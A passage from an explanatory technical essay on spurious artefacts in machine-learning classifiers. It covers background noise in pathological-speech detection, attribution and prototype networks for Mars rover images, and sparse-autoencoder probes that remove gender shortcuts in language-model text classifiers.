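The score is the weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into an F1 for each class, then averages these weighted by class size. Jouaiti and Ma don't give a chance level, which differs between collections. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on the dysarthria and Parkinson's collections, where the groups are of similar size. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 people (76%) are not depressed. A classifier that always predicts "not depressed" has an F1 of 2 × 0.76 / 1.76 = 0.86 for that class and 0 for the other, so its weighted score is 0.76 × 0.86, or about 0.66.

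Even with the full recordings, the depression classifiers therefore did only slightly better than always giving the same answer. With the largest set of sound measurements, they scored exactly 0.66 on the full recordings. When the classifiers do as well with silence as with speech in this collection, it may be because they learned little from either.

The Parkinson's results are mixed. In MDVR-KCL, silence scored no better than chance with wav2vec, while the full recordings scored 0.74. In Neurovoz, the first second scored nearly as well as the full recording, but 90% of those first seconds contain speech, so that result is weak evidence about the background. Silence in Neurovoz still scored above 0.5, even though all participants were recorded with the same equipment in the same conditions.

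The audit's highest score for detecting an illness from silence was 0.90, on TORGO, but this came from testing only three people, a fifth of the 15 speakers. Random guessing would classify all three correctly one time in eight. Schu and colleagues tested every TORGO speaker in turn, which is more reliable. Five of their seven classifiers did much better on silence than on speech, and one scored 71% on speech and 100% on silence. But their two wav2vec classifiers scored only 58% on silence, so the audit's 0.90 may depend partly on which three speakers were tested.

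All the speakers in UCLASS stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted where each recording was made instead of the diagnosis. The score of 0.89 suggests that silence carries information about the room. That information would become an artefact in any collection where the room correlates with the diagnosis.

The "silence" may also contain some of the speech that the test was meant to remove. The program used to find silence initially counted a stretch of audio as speech only if it scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quiet or slurred speech could score lower, and patients with dysarthria or Parkinson's are the most likely to speak that way.

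### Whether whole-recording networks rely on the background

Even a perfect score from silence would show only that the group can be identified from the background, as with the radar networks trained on the ground alone. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they haven't shown where the performance on full recordings comes from. Classifiers they trained on the first second scored 0.65 to 0.84 on full recordings, which suggests that some of the useful information is present throughout a recording.

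Adding room noise from each group's recordings to the recordings of the other group at test time would show whether a classifier trained on full recordings uses that noise. The tester would take the noise from gaps in the speech. As a control, the tester would add equally loud noise from other members of the same group. If the other group's noise changed many more answers than the control did, and changed them towards that group, the classifier would be relying on the difference between the rooms. The original noise would remain underneath and could weaken the effect. Recording a few healthy people in the clinic and a few patients in the laboratory would avoid this problem and leave no traces of editing.

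Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, ran a related test with planted noise. They took clean recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy people, and added a different background to each group, such as kitchen noise for one and living-room noise for the other. The speech was 100 times as powerful as the noise. They trained a small network on the noisy recordings and a classifier on top of wav2vec 2.0, then tested both with and without the noise:

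| Network and training | Noisy test speech | Clean test speech |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 99.9% | 54.1% |
| Small network, noises shared exactly | 70.5% | 68.3% |
| Small network, noises estimated from gaps | 76.3% | 67.4% |
| wav2vec, ordinary training | 98.1% | 70.3% |
| wav2vec, noises shared exactly | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| wav2vec, noises estimated from gaps | 86.3% | 77.3% |

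After ordinary training, the small network did little better than guessing once the noise was removed, although every training example had contained speech. The network in the second row had not been trained on clean recordings either, yet it classified 68.3% of them correctly, so their unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result. A network can therefore come to rely on faint noise when the noise separates the groups. In this experiment the noise separated them perfectly, which background noise in real rooms may not do.

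In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers trained on real recordings from ADReSSo, a cleaned selection from the Pitt corpus. They added artificial noise or echo to the recordings without retraining the classifiers. The effects of noise and echo differed most in a classifier that used the first layer of a speech network, where noise changed up to 51% of the diagnoses and echo changed 8%. Some diagnoses also changed in the most accurate classifier, which used the twelfth layer.

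These classifiers rely on the background, but they may not have learned it as a shortcut. The amount of noise in the original data did not differ significantly between patients and healthy speakers, and the loudest added noise was as powerful as the speech, so the changes may come from the noise being unfamiliar.

The echo results fit better with a learned shortcut. By Kopar and colleagues' measure, the patients' training recordings had less echo than those of the healthy speakers, and adding echo mostly changed answers from "Alzheimer's" to "healthy". A classifier that had learned the difference between the recording rooms would do the same. However, the measure also depends on how people speak, and adding the same echo to every recording does not reproduce the effect of swapping two real rooms.

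### Sharing the noise or removing it

The lower rows for each network in the table show an attempt at correction. Amiri and Kodrasi added each group's noise to the other group's recordings, so that both noises appeared with both labels. For a healthy recording yₕ and noise nₚ from a patient's recording, the new training example is

yₕ + √(Pₕ / Pₚ) × nₚ

where Pₕ and Pₚ are the power of the healthy person's and the patient's speech. The factor keeps the noise equally strong relative to the speech. If the healthy person's speech has four times the power, the patient's noise gets twice the amplitude before it goes under that speech.

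Using the exact noise almost closed the gap between results on noisy and clean test speech. In a real collection, however, the noise isn't available by itself. When Amiri and Kodrasi estimated it from the pauses between words, a gap of about 9 points remained for both networks. This was much smaller than before, but the networks still relied on the noise to some extent.

Removing the noise can create new artefacts, although it seems simpler and worked fairly well on the Pitt recordings. Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, gave each of four emotions its own background noise and then cleaned the recordings with a speech-enhancement network. A classifier trained and tested on the cleaned recordings reached up to 85.4% accuracy, whereas one given only noise-free speech reached 59.3%. The extra accuracy must have come from leftover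 noise or from distortions that varied with the noise. Cleaning may have had a similar effect in the 2026 audit, where it raised one silence score for MDVR-KCL from 0.52 to 0.87, although with about seven test speakers this could also be chance.

### Heatmaps of sound

Heatmaps for audio usually lie over a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other, in which brightness shows the strength of the sound. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) made such heatmaps with six methods, which marked different parts of the same spectrogram. The marks tended to lie at high frequencies, perhaps on particular speech sounds, but people could not easily interpret them. A second classifier, given only the heatmaps, could identify the patients with up to 89% accuracy. As in Cardozo's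 experiment, the heatmaps therefore contained information that people could not read.

These recordings came from a soundproof booth. In an ordinary room, marks at high frequencies could also mean that the network was using microphone hiss.

Sounds also overlap in a spectrogram. A voice and a ventilation fan can both contribute to the same point, but the heatmap has only one value for that point. In a photograph, by contrast, a copyright tag hides whatever is behind it, so its pixels show only the tag. Steady noise also has no particular location to mark, whereas a cough does.

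*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) turns the important parts of a spectrogram back into sound. A listener might recognise a hum that they would have missed in a picture, but where the voice and the hum overlap, they would still hear both.

### Pauses as a symptom

A network that relies on the gaps between words may be using a real sign of illness rather than an artefact. *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) lists more frequent pauses among the possible signs of Alzheimer's, and a review, *The order in speech disorder* (2025), describes a study in which adding measurements of pauses significantly improved detection. Pauses may matter in other illnesses too. *Assessing clinical utility of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence approaches* (2021) measured the share of silence in the speech of people with multiple sclerosis,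 on the assumption that tired speakers stop to rest.

Although the background hum during a pause comes from the room, the length of the pause can be a symptom of illness. Liu and colleagues joined the silent stretches together and did not use their lengths, so long pauses are unlikely to explain the 98.9% result. Jouaiti and Ma also joined the silent stretches. The joined recordings may still contain some information about pauses, because a person who pauses often leaves more joins. Breathing may also remain audible.

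Two edits to the test recordings could show whether a network relies on the length of the pauses or on the sound in them. The first would fill every pause with the same room noise without changing its length. The second would keep the original noise but cut or extend every pause to the same length. If the network relied on length, its predictions would change mainly after the second edit. If it relied on sound, the first edit would change them more, although the original room noise would still be audible under the words.

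A program that detects pauses by looking for silence may miss them in a noisy recording, so the measured length of a pause can depend on the room. Gauder and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets* that differences in recording conditions don't affect analyses that use transcripts or manual alignment of the speech. A transcript with hand-marked times would preserve the pauses without the background noise, but it would also lose the quiet or breathy voice that can be a sign of Parkinson's disease.

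## Image classifiers for Mars rovers

A team building a classifier for a Mars rover cannot take test photographs of a place before the rover gets there, whereas researchers who suspect that a speech network relies on room noise can record more people in another room. Photographs of Mars are plentiful, but few are labelled. *Mars Image Content Classification* (Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a search tool for an archive of more than a million images from NASA's Curiosity rover, of which the team labelled 2,900 for its latest classifier. *Mars-Bench* (Purohit, Gajera and colleagues, 2025) reports that other Mars collections need planetary scientists to label them, which can take months or years. Its boulder collection has 39 training images.

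Wagstaff's group trained a network on photographs from Curiosity's first 948 Martian days, in 19 classes such as "drill hole" and "sun". It correctly classified 99.6% of the training images, 78.3% of 300 images from the next thousand days and 74.5% of 600 later ones. The group reports that accuracy declined as the rover reached new places, though the 4-point difference between the two later sets could be due to chance, given their size. Splitting the images by date is a stricter test than splitting them at random, because the test images show new terrain. But it can't reveal whether the network relies on an artefact that travels with the rover, such as a difference between its cameras.

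### The duty to verify

NASA also has formal rules for checking software before use. They require independent verification for certain categories of project and a test of every condition in safety-critical code (NASA, 2022). For example, a program might stop the drill if the battery is low and the motor is hot. In a test very close to the definition of reliance, testers must show that the decision changes when each condition is switched between true and false and the other stays the same.

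The same test would reveal little about a neural network, because the code mostly multiplies and adds, and what the network has learned is in its parameters. Testers could cover all of the code without finding out whether the answer "drill hole" depends on the hole. The European space standards body, ECSS, therefore gives guidelines specific to machine learning in its *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024).

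In *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations*, Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues (2022) wanted networks that could run on a rover and help it plan its path. This use is more demanding than helping people search an archive, where a network's errors can do little harm. They hoped that explanation tools would make such networks easier to verify.

### Attribution to neurons

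Researchers trained AlexNet, an older design for classifying photographs, on 1,132 Curiosity images in five classes: close-up rock, distant landscape, drill hole, other rover part and sun. The network has 58.3 million parameters, or about 51,500 for every training image. It correctly classified 91.6% of the training images and 84.2% of 153 test images.

The test figure may be too high, because the training and test sets could contain copies of the same photograph. Lundstrom and colleagues report 1,449 images, with 206 of drill holes in the training set alone. Wagstaff's collection, which they cite as their source, has 836 photographs in these five classes, 65 of them of drill holes. They say they removed altered copies before splitting the images at random, but many rotated or flipped copies probably remained, unless some images came from elsewhere.

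Their method applies integrated gradients to neurons inside the network instead of pixels. They split the network in two at a dense layer, where every neuron is connected to every neuron in the previous layer. The first part, H, turns an image x into a list of neuron values, and the second part, G, turns that list into a probability for each class. The formula then uses H(x) in place of the pixel values, with a baseline of zero for every neuron, the lowest value these neurons can have. The result, Aᵢⱼ(x), is the contribution of neuron i to the probability of class j for image x.

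To describe what a neuron usually does, they average its contributions over all images with the same correct label k:

Eᵢⱼᵏ = average of Aᵢⱼ(x) over the images x with label k

If j and k are both "drill hole", a positive value means the neuron tends to push drill-hole images towards the right answer. If j is "drill hole" and k is "sun", a positive value means it pushes sun images towards a wrong answer. On landscape images, one neuron in the paper raised the output for "distant landscape" and lowered the outputs for the other four classes. On sun images, it also raised the output for "distant landscape" and slightly lowered the one for "sun".

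They also rank the neurons by overall usefulness, using each neuron's contribution to the loss instead of to the class probability. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right class. A neuron's score is its average contribution to the loss with the sign reversed, so the neurons that reduce the loss most come first. The same increase in p reduces the loss more when the network is unsure. Raising p from 50% to 50.2% reduces it by 0.0040, while raising p from 95% to 95.2% reduces it by 0.0021. Most neurons scored near zero, and few were among the top 5% for more than one class.

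### Removing the drill-hole neurons

Lundstrom and colleagues tested these numbers by removing neurons at test time, which they did by setting them to zero. In the layer they studied, 3,894 neurons were active on at least some training images. Accuracy soon dropped when they removed the highest-ranked neurons first, but it fell much less when they removed neurons at random or from the bottom of the ranking.

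The researchers then removed neurons in order of their average contribution to the "drill hole" class. Removing the first 400, about a tenth of the active neurons, reduced accuracy on drill-hole images to zero without changing accuracy on the other four classes. Accuracy on "other rover part" began to fall only after about 3,500 neurons had been removed. With every neuron removed, the network classified all images as "close-up rock".

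This is good evidence that the attributions identify neurons the network needs for a particular class. It comes from few images, since fewer than 30 of the 153 test images would show drill holes if the classes were in the same proportions as in training. But a fall to zero is hard to explain by chance.

However, it doesn't show what in the photograph those 400 neurons respond to. They could be responding to the hole, the powder around it, or the lighting of a camera that often photographs holes. The same problem arises in the two-step network for the horse score, where hidden units A (shape plus tag) and B (twice the tag) each get an attribution of 2 on a tagged horse. Removing either unit lowers the score from 4 to 2, so a network that answers "horse" only above 2 would miss the horse. The two units look equally important on both measures, even though B responds only to the tag.

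The neuron test cannot rule out an artefact. A tester could also cover the hole in some test photographs with plausible rock and check whether the 400 neurons are then less active than after the same edit elsewhere in the picture.

### Accuracy after pruning

Lundstrom and colleagues also used the ranking to make the network small enough for a spacecraft's computer. They removed the lowest-ranked 95% of neurons from each of three layers, which left about 3.9 million parameters. Accuracy fell to 56.7%, and retraining the remaining network brought it back to 88.9%.

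The paper reports an accuracy of 88.9% after pruning, compared with 91.6% for the full network, both measured on the training set. Elsewhere it claims 95.3% for the pruned network "on the standard test set", which would be 11 points better than the full network did on test images. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear how well the pruned network classifies new photographs.

Pruning by rank could favour neurons that respond to an artefact. Such neurons reduce the loss on the training images, so they rank high and stay. If the artefact predicts the label well enough, neurons that respond to the intended feature may add little and rank low. Retraining then changes the remaining parameters, so attributions from the original network no longer describe the pruned one. The smaller network is easier to run and perhaps to test, but its 3.9 million parameters are still too many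 to check one by one.

### Networks that compare images with examples

In *Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Vasu, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead built the explanation into the classifier. They used a design from *This Looks Like That* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2018). The network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with *prototypes*, which are stored parts of training images.

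The early layers turn an image into a grid, often 7 × 7, with a list of numbers for each position. A prototype is a list of the same length. The network calculates the distance d between the prototype and each position, and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small number that keeps the result finite when d is zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity in the grid, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of these maxima. Training repeatedly replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of its class, so there is always a real picture to show for it.

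In Chen's example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to the head of another clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others. With only these two prototypes, the scores would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 for Brewer's. The network adds up these weighted similarities to classify the photograph, whereas a heatmap is calculated afterwards.

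Vasu and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of Wagstaff's 19 classes and the same split by date. The archive displays only answers in which the network has at least 90% confidence, so they also measured accuracy on those alone:

| Network | Accuracy, all test images | Accuracy, confident answers | Images below 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, ordinary | 81.3% | 85.6% | 12.0% |
| VGG19, prototypes | 75.1% | 82.5% | 19.8% |
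| ResNet18, ordinary | 79.5% | 86.3% | 15.5% |
| ResNet18, prototypes | 74.8% | 83.0% | 24.5% |

Using prototypes lowered accuracy on all images by about 5 or 6 percentage points. On confident answers, the drop was about 2.5 points according to the paper's text, but 3.1 and 3.3 points according to its table. Adjusting the confidence values to match how often the network is right raised the VGG19 version's accuracy on confident answers to 94.9%, but it meant withholding 53.8% of the images.

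### Checking the prototypes

Many prototypes of a class were near copies of each other or came from the same photograph. Vasu and colleagues therefore added a loss term that encourages variety, which raised test accuracy by about 2 points (not included in the table). They then counted how many different training images the best-matching prototypes came from, and how often those prototypes belonged to the same class as the test image. The best match came from the right class in almost 80% of "night sky" images, but in only 10% to 15% of images of loose rocks and layered rocks.

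This check counts a match from the right class as correct evidence, but the match may still be an artefact. If a tag appeared in every drill-hole photograph, a prototype of the tag would belong to the class "drill hole" and pass the check, so somebody also has to look at the prototypes.

Looking at the prototypes did explain one mistake. When the network misclassified a photograph of the sun as night sky, the three best matches were patches of empty sky. For a sun photograph that it classified correctly, the best match was a bright, round shape. Another example shows the target that Curiosity photographs to calibrate its mast cameras. Two of the four best matches were patches of rocky background, with weights of −0.45 and −0.44. The paper describes the background as guiding the network to the right answer, but a negative weight lowers the score, so the network was right despite those two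 matches. Judging by these prototypes, its score depends on the ground around the target.

These are a few selected images, and the paper reports no test with users. The researchers planned one and wanted users to be able to report bad evidence. Some later work also lacks user tests. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses automatic measures of how closely prototypes resemble an image, because human ratings were not feasible.

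### When a resemblance misleads

The network matches patches by comparing lists of numbers, though a person who sees two matched patches will assume that it matched them for their obvious visual similarity. Two patches can have similar lists without looking alike, or look alike and have different lists. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated both in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using photographs of 200 bird species.

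The researchers first added noise too faint for people to notice, to make a prototype match a different part of the image. In one photograph, the prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's belly. They could move at least one of the five best matches in 99.5% of 200 photographs for one network and 93% for another. Nobody is likely to add such noise to pictures from Mars, but the result shows that a network can treat parts of images as similar when they look different to people.

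Their other experiment is closer to an ordinary artefact. They saved the images of 100 randomly chosen species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which changes them in ways people hardly notice, and left the other 100 species alone. Networks trained on this mixture had these accuracies:

| Base network | Test images compressed as in training | Original test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
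| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Only the images of the compressed species differ between the two tests, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from them. If all species have similar numbers of test images, accuracy on those species fell by 63 to 72 points. The networks clearly relied on the compression. Yet the explanation for a compressed photograph showed part of a bird next to a similar part of another bird, which looks like a good reason for the classification. When Hoffmann's group removed the compression, the similarity score dropped sharply, although the two patches still looked the same.

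To correct this, they compressed each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, so that compression no longer predicted the label. Accuracy was then 75% to 77% on the partly compressed test images and 76% to 78% on the originals, although some unexpected changes in similarity remained.

Even when an image visibly resembles a prototype, it can be unclear which feature mattered. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes an inconsistent prototype for computer-drawn birds. Its method split the prototype into two consistent ones, one for a red wing with a leg and one for a leg only. A match with the original prototype would not have shown whether the wing mattered.

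Curiosity's photographs come from two cameras on its mast and one on its arm. A prototype that shows a drill hole could match a photograph of another drill hole because both show holes, or because the same camera took both pictures. Comparing photographs of one hole from different cameras would help to tell which, since a large drop in similarity would suggest that the match depends on the camera or the viewing conditions. Purohit and colleagues keep some of their Mars image collections separate by camera or mission, so researchers can train a network on images from one camera or mission and test it on images from another.

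## Text classifiers built on language models from few labels

Researchers can test a Mars classifier on images from another camera, but some collections contain no example that separates an artefact from the intended feature. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such a collection from short professional biographies. Every nurse in their training data was a woman and every professor was a man, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession and still get every training label right. They used a small classifier on top of a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text, which is a common design for tasks with few labels.

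### Probes

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. These numbers are the model's activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from the activations, while the language model itself stays unchanged. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

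Here x is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in x, b is a constant, and p is the probability of the label.

Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a small language model that represents each token with 512 numbers, so their probe had only 513 parameters. Having so few parameters makes probes attractive when labels are scarce, but a probe can still learn chance associations. The larger Gemma-2-9B represents each token with 3,584 numbers. With fewer training examples than that, a linear probe can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are shuffled.

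As with retrained removal, a probe's accuracy shows what information the activations contain, not whether the original network uses it. Someone who wants to use the language model and the probe together as a classifier needs to know which information the probe uses, but can't tell this by reading its 512 weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

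x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as x, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this token, which is zero for most features. The constant b is the same for every token, and ε(x) is the part of x that the sum doesn't reproduce. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, or 32,768 for each part of the model. The average number of features active at a token ranged from 3 to 215, depending on the part.

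Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of text but no labels. It minimises

‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

where x̂ is the sum without ε(x). The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

Features are meant to correspond to things a person can name, which single neurons rarely do. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how interpretable the most influential features and neurons in the biography classifier were. The features averaged 81.5 and the neurons 36.0. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.

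For a linear probe on the same activation, feature i adds fᵢ(x) × (w·vᵢ) to the score. Suppose a "nurse" score is 1 × nursing + 3 × she, where each feature is 1 if the biography contains such words and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as the horse score. If the classifier labels a biography "nurse" when the score is above 2 and "professor" otherwise, it labels female nurses correctly but male nurses as professors.

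### Biographies of nurses and professors

The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a public collection with labels for profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained the probe only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, using activations from the next-to-last layer averaged over all tokens. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

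They first looked for the features that mattered most to the classifier. The effect of a feature on one biography is

m(feature set to 0) − m(feature unchanged)

where m is the loss, −log p for the right label. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects with integrated gradients, using ten steps and a baseline of zero. They added up the effects over all tokens in a biography and averaged them over biographies. This left 67 features above their threshold, from several layers of the model.

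They then inspected each of the 67 features by hand, looking at the passages that activated it most in The Pile, a large general text collection, and at the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. One feature responded to words about women in biographies and made the language model more likely to continue with "husband" or "née", so they rejected it. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), and they kept it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero for every input. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biased biographies with these features still switched off.

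These are the accuracies on the balanced set:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons switched off, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features switched off, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features switched off, chosen by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
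| The same, with the probe retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column counts "nurse" as the answer "woman" and "professor" as "man". A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% there.

Because the four groups are equally large, the first two columns give the accuracy on biographies that break the training pattern (male nurses and female professors), which is profession − gender + 50%. For the original classifier this is 61.9 − 87.4 + 50 = 24.5%, so it predicted the profession associated with the person's gender about three times out of four. On female nurses and male professors it was right 99% of the time. After the correction and retraining, accuracy was 91% on the biographies that break the pattern and 95% on those that fit it, so the classifier may still have relied slightly on gender.

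In the invented nurse example, switching off the "she" feature leaves every nurse with a score of 1, below the threshold of 2, so the classifier labels them all professors. Retraining could help by raising the weight on nursing words or lowering the threshold. The biased biographies are good enough for retraining because the probe can no longer use the switched-off features to infer gender.

The two comparisons that used balanced labels had information that the hand selection lacked, but choosing neurons with those labels still worked much worse than choosing features by hand. Marks and colleagues had also planned to select neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The keyword classifier, which compares each biography with words such as "triage" and "dissertation", did fairly well. Like the hand selection, it depends on a person's idea of what the task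 is about.

### Deleting the gendered words

Marks and colleagues, who call their method SHIFT, did not try the simplest remedy, deleting the words that reveal gender. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested this by removing pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies. An ordinary probe then reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% in the worst group, without any sparse autoencoder.

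That probe used an early layer of Pythia-70M. A probe on the layer that Marks and colleagues used reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with their 93.1%. Someone with only the biased biographies could not have measured which layer would do better, so 86.5% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs, and the autoencoder may have helped somewhat after all.

The post also reports which of the 55 features mattered. Ten come from the very start of the model, where a token's activation doesn't yet depend on the words around it, so they can respond only to individual words. Switching off just those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when the other 45 were switched off. Most of the correction therefore required only recognising words like "she". The post concludes that the biographies are too easy a test, not that the method is bad.

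A harder test would use an artefact that no list of words can capture, such as a polite tone or a style of argument. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) studied a somewhat harder problem in Gemma-2-9B, which was to remove stereotypes about professions and education while keeping the model's ability to recognise the demographic group that a name suggests. Deleting words would destroy that ability, but switching off selected features removed the stereotypes and preserved it. Features chosen by their effect on the output worked better for race and gender stereotypes about professions, while features chosen by correlation worked better for education.

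### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

If features correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and be more robust to misleading data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a place is in Italy. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text and repeated the main tests with another model.

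To build each feature probe, they found the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations. To imitate a developer's choice, they picked whichever method did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with the feature probes added. This is fairer than picking the feature probe that scores best on the test data, since one of many probes will do well by luck.

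With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the feature probes won the selection for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test result. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- *Scarce data*: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- *Class imbalance*: between 5% and 95% of the examples in one class.
- *Wrong labels*: up to half of the training labels flipped.
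- *Changed conditions*: eight tasks with altered test texts, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

Feature probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or label error. For label error, the researchers compared one feature probe directly with logistic regression, because corrupted validation data isn't a reliable basis for choosing a method. They made the same comparison under changed conditions, and logistic regression generally did better there.

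The results for the smallest training sets are of little help to a developer choosing a method, because several methods had perfect validation scores with a handful of examples and the selection rule broke ties in favour of the feature probes. But feature probes also did worse on average than logistic regression when the researchers compared the two directly, so the tie-breaking rule can't explain the negative result.

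An earlier study found a small advantage for feature probes that used every token of a text instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result, with feature probes beating ordinary probes on 19.6% of 60 tasks. When they also gave the ordinary probes a sensible way to combine tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

One classifier used a single feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.999, and the feature's description fitted the task exactly. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. Someone inspecting the feature would have been right to approve it as relevant, but the classifier would still have failed in French.

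### Artefacts in the text collections

The same study used features to look for artefacts in the tasks themselves. For each of a number of tasks, the researchers found the single feature that best predicted the label and had a language model describe it from examples. Several descriptions had nothing to do with the task:

| Task | AUC of one feature | Automatic description | How the paper classes the feature |
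|---|---|---|---|
| Headline from the Obama years | 0.782 | Strings of numbers | Possibly spurious |
| Text written by an AI system | 0.816 | Statistical or numerical data | Possibly spurious |
| Question about a cause | 0.947 | Questions that begin with "Why?" | Possibly spurious |
| Fake news | 0.968 | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | Clever |
| Place in Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers | Right feature, wrong description |
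| News category (three tasks) | 0.988–0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation | Responds to the length of the text |

In the task of telling AI text from human text, the feature was active mainly on full stops. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space, which matters a great deal for a probe that uses only the last token. This difference may be an accident of how the files were saved, in which case it would not help classify text from other sources.

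Kantamneni and colleagues showed that this could be found without a sparse autoencoder. They ran the ordinary probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens from The Pile and listed the highest-scoring tokens, which were mostly punctuation. They do see one advantage in sparse autoencoder features, which can show separately the influences that an ordinary probe mixes into a single ranking. In the biographies, a probe's ranking might have listed "she" and "nurse" side by side. A person could have sorted those two words without help, but separating two tones of voice would be harder.

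Adding a full stop to human texts and removing it from AI texts would show whether the probe relies on it.

### Judging features when the labels cannot decide

Accuracy on the biased biographies cannot show whether a classifier relies on profession or gender. The people who inspected the 67 features supplied the missing information that the task was to predict profession. An expert who rejects the agar in a heatmap of a sugar-beet leaf also supplies knowledge of the task. Unlike a heatmap, though, features can separate properties that have no distinct location in the input.

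The experiment doesn't show that the inspectors would have discovered an artefact they didn't expect. Marks and colleagues say the method works without advance knowledge of the unintended signal, but they created the link between gender and profession themselves. People who had been warned also did better in Adebayo's study of dog classifiers. An uninformed person would probably still have noticed the features for "he" and for female names, which are easy to recognise. It is less certain that they would have noticed a feature for text length whose description mentions programming notation.

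A feature's description can be wrong because it is based on the examples where the feature is strongest. The feature may respond to other things when it is weaker, or behave differently in the collection at hand than in general text. Marks and colleagues also noticed that their raters tended to name a topic, such as politics, when the feature responded to a grammatical form, such as plural nouns. An interpretable feature also may not be something the model has learned. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work that found interpretable features even in sparse autoencoders for language models with random parameters.

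People can disagree about whether a feature is relevant even when its description is correct. The paper counts a feature for conspiracy theories as a clever way to detect fake news, but a classifier that relied on it could flag an accurate article about a conspiracy theory. It counts a feature for "Why?" as possibly spurious, although people usually ask about causes that way. Some features can't be classed as simply relevant or spurious. In British hospitals, "sister" is the title of a senior nurse, so a feature for that word would carry information about both gender and profession.

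Using a language model to judge the features doesn't avoid these problems. Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 rank eight features by their relevance to "living room" and to the change of language. It ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last, yet that feature had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.648. Its lead over the "living room" feature is too small to mean much with 300 test sentences, but both did better than guessing. Keeping only the feature that o1 ranked first raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, but didn't help on a third.

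In another test, three language models judged whether 1,000 sentences from a standard collection were grammatical, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. The paper treats these labels as mistakes, and some clearly are. But the models rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but correct English.

### Probes on new kinds of text

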